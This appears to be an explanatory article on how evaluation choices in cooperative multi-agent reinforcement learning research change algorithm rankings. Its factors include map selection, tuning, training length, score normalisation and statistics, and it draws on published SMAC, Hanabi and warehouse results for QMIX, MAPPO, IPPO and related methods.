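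The studies disagree less than they seem to. In the 2025 warehouse results, QPLEX succeeded, but the Edinburgh study had not tested it, and QMIX still scored almost zero in all three tasks. In foraging, the Edinburgh study had already found that QMIX could collect everything on a small grid. Together, the results suggest that value decomposition can learn from sparse rewards but often fails to.

Differences in training length also complicate the comparison. The Edinburgh study gave on-policy algorithms ten times as many steps as off-policy ones, because they learn from each step fewer times. In the warehouse, QMIX trained for 4 million steps and MAPPO for 40 million. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave both 40 million, and QMIX still failed. Short training alone therefore probably doesn't explain its failure in the Edinburgh study, although the later warehouse tasks were also harder.

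The studies also differ in tuning. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned every algorithm on one task from each benchmark, then applied the best settings to that benchmark's other tasks. They also found that having all agents share one network raised average returns on every benchmark except the matrix games, especially when rewards were sparse. In the 2025 study, every algorithm except HAPPO shared its policy network, which may have put HAPPO at a disadvantage.

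### Six maps instead of 14

Researchers can also change a ranking by choosing which scenarios to report, without running a new experiment. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, using the original SMAC data, which SMAC's designers had published in full.

Gorsane and colleagues confirmed that QMIX performed better than VDN and learned faster across all 14 maps. They then kept only six maps: corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 3s_vs_5z, 5m_vs_6m, 2s_vs_1sc and bane_vs_bane. Both the number of maps and the mix of easy, medium and hard ones are typical of published papers. On these six, the final difference in performance disappeared, and VDN learned faster.

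The original win rates show where QMIX's advantage went. Over all 14 maps, QMIX led VDN by an average of 11.9 points. Its lead was 68 points on MMM2 and 49 points on 27m_vs_30m. Those two maps alone account for

(68 + 49) / 14 ≈ 8.4 points

or about 70% of the gap, and the smaller selection leaves out both. QMIX's lead was real, but it came mostly from two maps with large, difficult battles.

There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps out of 14, and Gorsane and colleagues don't report how many of these selections would erase the difference. Their example shows that a reasonable-looking selection can change the conclusion, but not how often this happens. It can happen without dishonesty, because a team with limited computing time has to leave out some maps and may find reasons to prefer those on which its own algorithm does well.

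### One algorithm, many published scores

Scores are also hard to compare across papers, because the same algorithm can score very differently on the same map. Gorsane and colleagues collected published results for QMIX on MMM2 and found a wide spread. Differences in environment version and training length explained part of it. But scores still differed between papers that matched on these and every other reported detail, so unreported details must have mattered too.

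Three papers illustrate the problem: the original SMAC paper, the 2026 paper that introduced MAGIC, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021), which retuned QMIX and trained it for up to 10 million steps. The table shows QMIX's win rates in percent.

| Map | SMAC paper (2019) | Yu and colleagues (2021) | *MAGIC* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
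| 3s5z | 97 | 88.3 | 92.4 |
| MMM2 | 69 | 87.5 | 74.2 |
| corridor | 1 | 84.4 | 48.2 |

A new algorithm that wins 60% of battles on the corridor map would look very strong compared with the 2019 figure but weak compared with the 2021 one. Later papers do not always report higher scores, so steady improvements to the code can't explain all of the differences.

Readers often lack the information to resolve such differences. Gorsane and colleagues surveyed 75 papers on cooperative learning published between 2016 and 2022. The table shows how many of them followed each of several basic practices.

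| Practice | Papers, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Reported the length of training | 65 |
| Reported the number of training runs | 53 |
| Reported how much results varied | 49 |
| Tested in more than one environment | 38 |
| Published the code | 36 |
| Reported the number of test episodes | 26 |
| Used a statistical test | 1 |

In the survey, QMIX appeared in 35 papers and SMAC in 37, and 13 papers used SMAC as their only benchmark. About 110 of the 150 algorithms appeared in only one paper, so most new algorithms had no independent test among these papers.

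*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) extended the survey with 29 papers from April to December 2022. QMIX's published scores still varied widely, except on easy maps such as 8m. A fifth of the new papers did not explain how they combined results from several runs, and the share that reported a measure of spread had hardly changed. Researchers were using more of SMAC's harder maps, but they seldom used the foraging and warehouse tasks, where the Edinburgh study had found some of its clearest differences.

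Older algorithms such as COMA had disappeared from the comparisons, as had most independent learners. Singh and colleagues regret the loss of independent learners because a complex method must be compared with a simple one to show that its complexity is worthwhile.

### The return of PPO

The history of PPO shows how much a missing or badly tuned baseline can distort a field's judgement. Around 2020, cooperative learning researchers mostly developed value decomposition methods and tended to regard PPO as wasteful with data because it is on-policy. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, then tested PPO's independent version, IPPO, on 16 SMAC maps. IPPO clearly beat QMIX on three difficult maps, even though each agent estimated value from only its own observations.

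PPO limits how far a policy can profitably move in one update. It first divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one:

r = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

It then maximises the average of

min[ r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ]

Here o is the observation, and the advantage A measures how much better action a turned out than expected. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a good action has a probability of 0.5. Raising the probability to 0.6 improves the objective, but raising it further in that update brings no extra gain.

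Clipping probably helps in a team because each agent's partners then change more slowly, which eases the moving target problem. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed it, performance was poor on all six maps they tested. Lowering the learning rate did not have the same effect as clipping.

They also compared IPPO with early results for MAPPO, its counterpart with a centralised critic, and IPPO did far better. A few months later, Yu and colleagues reported very different results. The table shows win rates in percent after at most 10 million steps.

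| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 |

The 2020 results suggested that access to the full state could ruin learning, but the 2021 results suggest that the problem was largely how the critic received this information. SMAC's description of the full state leaves out details specific to each agent, such as its available actions. Yu and colleagues added these details to the critic's input and removed duplicates. On difficult maps, the critic did worse with SMAC's own description than with this input.

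### Small settings and large differences

Yu and colleagues found several other settings that could decide whether MAPPO looked strong. One is how many parts the program splits each batch of experience into before learning from it. Using the whole batch at once worked best on 22 of 23 maps. With four parts, MAPPO failed on every map the researchers selected for this test. Learning from the same batch 15 times, instead of five or ten, also hurt performance, especially on MMM2 and corridor. Splitting batches and reusing them many times are both common when training a single agent with PPO, so a researcher who copied standard settings could easily have dismissed MAPPO.

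To keep the comparison fair, Yu and colleagues searched equally large sets of settings for QMIX and for their own methods. The win rates of MAPPO and QMIX were then within a few points of each other on many maps, but MAPPO was far ahead on a few. On 6h_vs_8z, MAPPO won 88.3% of battles and QMIX won 9.4%.

Training length could also reverse the ranking. Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with published results for RODE, a method in which agents learn different roles. They reported MAPPO's win rate both after the same number of steps as RODE and at the end of MAPPO's longer training.

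| Map | RODE | MAPPO, same steps | MAPPO, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | 89.8 | 51.6 | 90.6 |
| 3s5z | 93.8 | 71.9 | 96.9 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 71.1 | 65.6 | 89.1 |
| corridor | 65.6 | 93.8 | 100.0 |

With equal training, RODE leads on three of these four maps. After longer training, MAPPO leads on all four, though barely on MMM2. RODE did not get this extra training, so the last column shows what MAPPO can eventually reach but not which algorithm would win with unlimited time.

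The value of a centralised critic also depended on the benchmark. IPPO and MAPPO performed similarly on most SMAC maps and in two-player Hanabi, where they scored 24.00 and 23.89 points. With five Hanabi players, however, IPPO averaged 20.75 points and MAPPO 23.04. Researchers who tested only on StarCraft could therefore conclude that the critic adds little and miss its benefit in larger Hanabi teams.

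The gap between MAPPO and QMIX was larger in Google Research Football than on most StarCraft maps. Across six football scenarios, MAPPO succeeded in 66% to 95% of attempts and QMIX in 3% to 16%. Every agent could see the whole state in these scenarios, so MAPPO had no informational advantage.

Better tuning also raised QMIX's ranking. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which appeared within weeks of *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO*, applied one set of code improvements to both QMIX and its successors. QMIX then beat all of its variants, including QPLEX, on SMAC and one other benchmark. The variants loosen QMIX's restriction on how individual values combine, and performance fell as the restriction became looser. Yet in the 2025 comparison, QPLEX was more consistent than QMIX. Rankings can therefore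 reverse with either tuning or the choice of benchmark.

### Fixed scenarios and better statistics

Gorsane and colleagues propose that benchmark designers name a minimum set of scenarios that every paper must report. Researchers could add others but could no longer leave out those where their algorithm does poorly. They also call for tests in more than one environment, equal tuning budgets for all algorithms being compared, and publication of the code, settings and raw results. These rules directly address selective reporting and unexplained differences.

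For the statistics, they recommend ten training runs per task and the **interquartile mean**, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs reach win rates of 0, 62, 78, 80, 84, 86, 90 and 100%. The failed run pulls the ordinary mean down to 72.5%, while the interquartile mean, which excludes that run, is 82%.

This robustness can also conceal failures. If the second-worst run also falls to 0%, the interquartile mean stays at 82%, although a quarter of all runs now fail completely. Gorsane and colleagues therefore also recommend performance profiles, which show what share of runs exceeds each possible score. A user who can train an agent only once needs that information.

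**Bootstrap intervals** show how uncertain an average is. A program draws a new sample from the existing runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. In the stratified version, it draws separately within each task, so every task keeps its weight.

Bootstrapping can't make up for too few runs. Resampling three different results with replacement gives only ten distinct samples per task, while five results give 126 and ten give 92,378. Combining tasks helps estimate the overall average, but it reveals little about a single task on which the algorithm ran three times.

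Averaging over tasks also requires a common scale. Both the Edinburgh study and the proposed protocol convert each return G to

(G − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

where the lowest and highest come from the algorithms in the comparison. An algorithm's score then depends on its competitors. In the 2025 results for Spread with eight agents, QMIX gets 0.93 on this scale because QPLEX and EOI did extremely badly. Without those two, QMIX's score drops to 0.52, although its own performance is the same. Fixed reference points for each task, such as the scores of a random policy and a perfect one, would avoid this.

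### What counts as equal training

The protocol follows the Edinburgh study and gives on-policy algorithms 20 million steps and off-policy algorithms 2 million. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave both the same number. Equal steps are reasonable when experience is hard to collect, as with real robots, but unequal steps make more sense in a fast simulator, where on-policy algorithms can gather experience quickly.

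A third option is to compare algorithms after equal computing time, but which algorithm this favors also depends on the benchmark. In the 2025 study, training on a foraging task took an average of about one hour with MAA2C and eight with QMIX. In the image games, it took almost four days with MAA2C and less than two with QMIX. Equal time would therefore have given MAA2C far more training than QMIX in foraging, but less in the image games.

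Exploration methods could take even longer. EMC needed 19 days on average for a warehouse task, compared with 12 hours for MAPPO. Reporting these times lets readers judge whether a small improvement is worth the extra computation, though it doesn't settle which budget is fair. Researchers leave out tasks and runs because experiments take so much computation. The main experiments in the Edinburgh study used 138,916 processor hours, or almost 16 years on a single processor.

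### One shared benchmark or many

Other fields have gained a lot from a single common test. *MARLlib* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that was the standard test of image classification for nearly a decade. With one dataset and one procedure, researchers could compare a new method with all earlier ones, and newcomers knew where to start.

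SMAC gave multi-agent learning some of the benefits of a shared benchmark. It provided common maps and code when many researchers still built their own environments. This made it possible to compare dozens of papers on QMIX and discover how much their results differed.

However, Hu and colleagues argue that the ImageNet model doesn't transfer easily to multi-agent learning. Designers of multi-agent tasks can change the number of agents, the map, the rewards and other features, so no single task represents the whole field. When one benchmark dominates, researchers are also tempted to adapt their algorithms to its peculiarities. Some SMAC battles, for example, were so repetitive that agents could win them without observing the enemy.

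Researchers also disagree about whether an algorithm should excel at one task or do well on many. Hu and colleagues favour breadth, and their library, MARLlib, runs 18 algorithms in more than 15 environments through a common interface to make results easier to reproduce and compare.

The reversals in the Edinburgh and 2025 studies support using a shared collection of varied tasks rather than a single game. Such a collection lets researchers compare results as they do with ImageNet, provided that its tasks and settings stay fixed. Researchers would still need to publish the result for each task, because an average over Pong and foraging would hide that QMIX and MAA2C each fail at one of them.

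### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Better tools have made careful comparisons easier. *BenchMARL* (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023) introduced a library that stores settings in a standard form and connects to the reporting tools of Gorsane and colleagues. It can produce interquartile means and bootstrap intervals automatically. But the library's own first benchmark used three runs per experiment instead of the recommended ten.

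Recent studies are similarly mixed. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested many kinds of task and reported computing times, but they used five runs and did not retune the algorithms. The 2026 paper on MAGIC also used five runs, and *Coopetition-Gym v1*, from the same year, used seven. The 2026 audit by Tessera and colleagues used the recommended ten, but it was meant to examine benchmarks, not to promote a new algorithm.

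Independent learners are also still in use. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) uses IPPO as its main baseline and builds its own method on it. This is only one example, but IPPO is the kind of simple baseline that Singh and colleagues found missing from the 2022 papers.

The range of tests has widened more slowly. In the reviews that Jin and colleagues cited in 2025, most of the recent papers still used SMAC. Many newer studies add SMACv2 or SMAC-Hard, but these are StarCraft battles too. Researchers also still compare algorithms trained for different lengths of time. In the 2026 comparison on SMACv2, QMIX and MAPPO trained for much longer than the new method.
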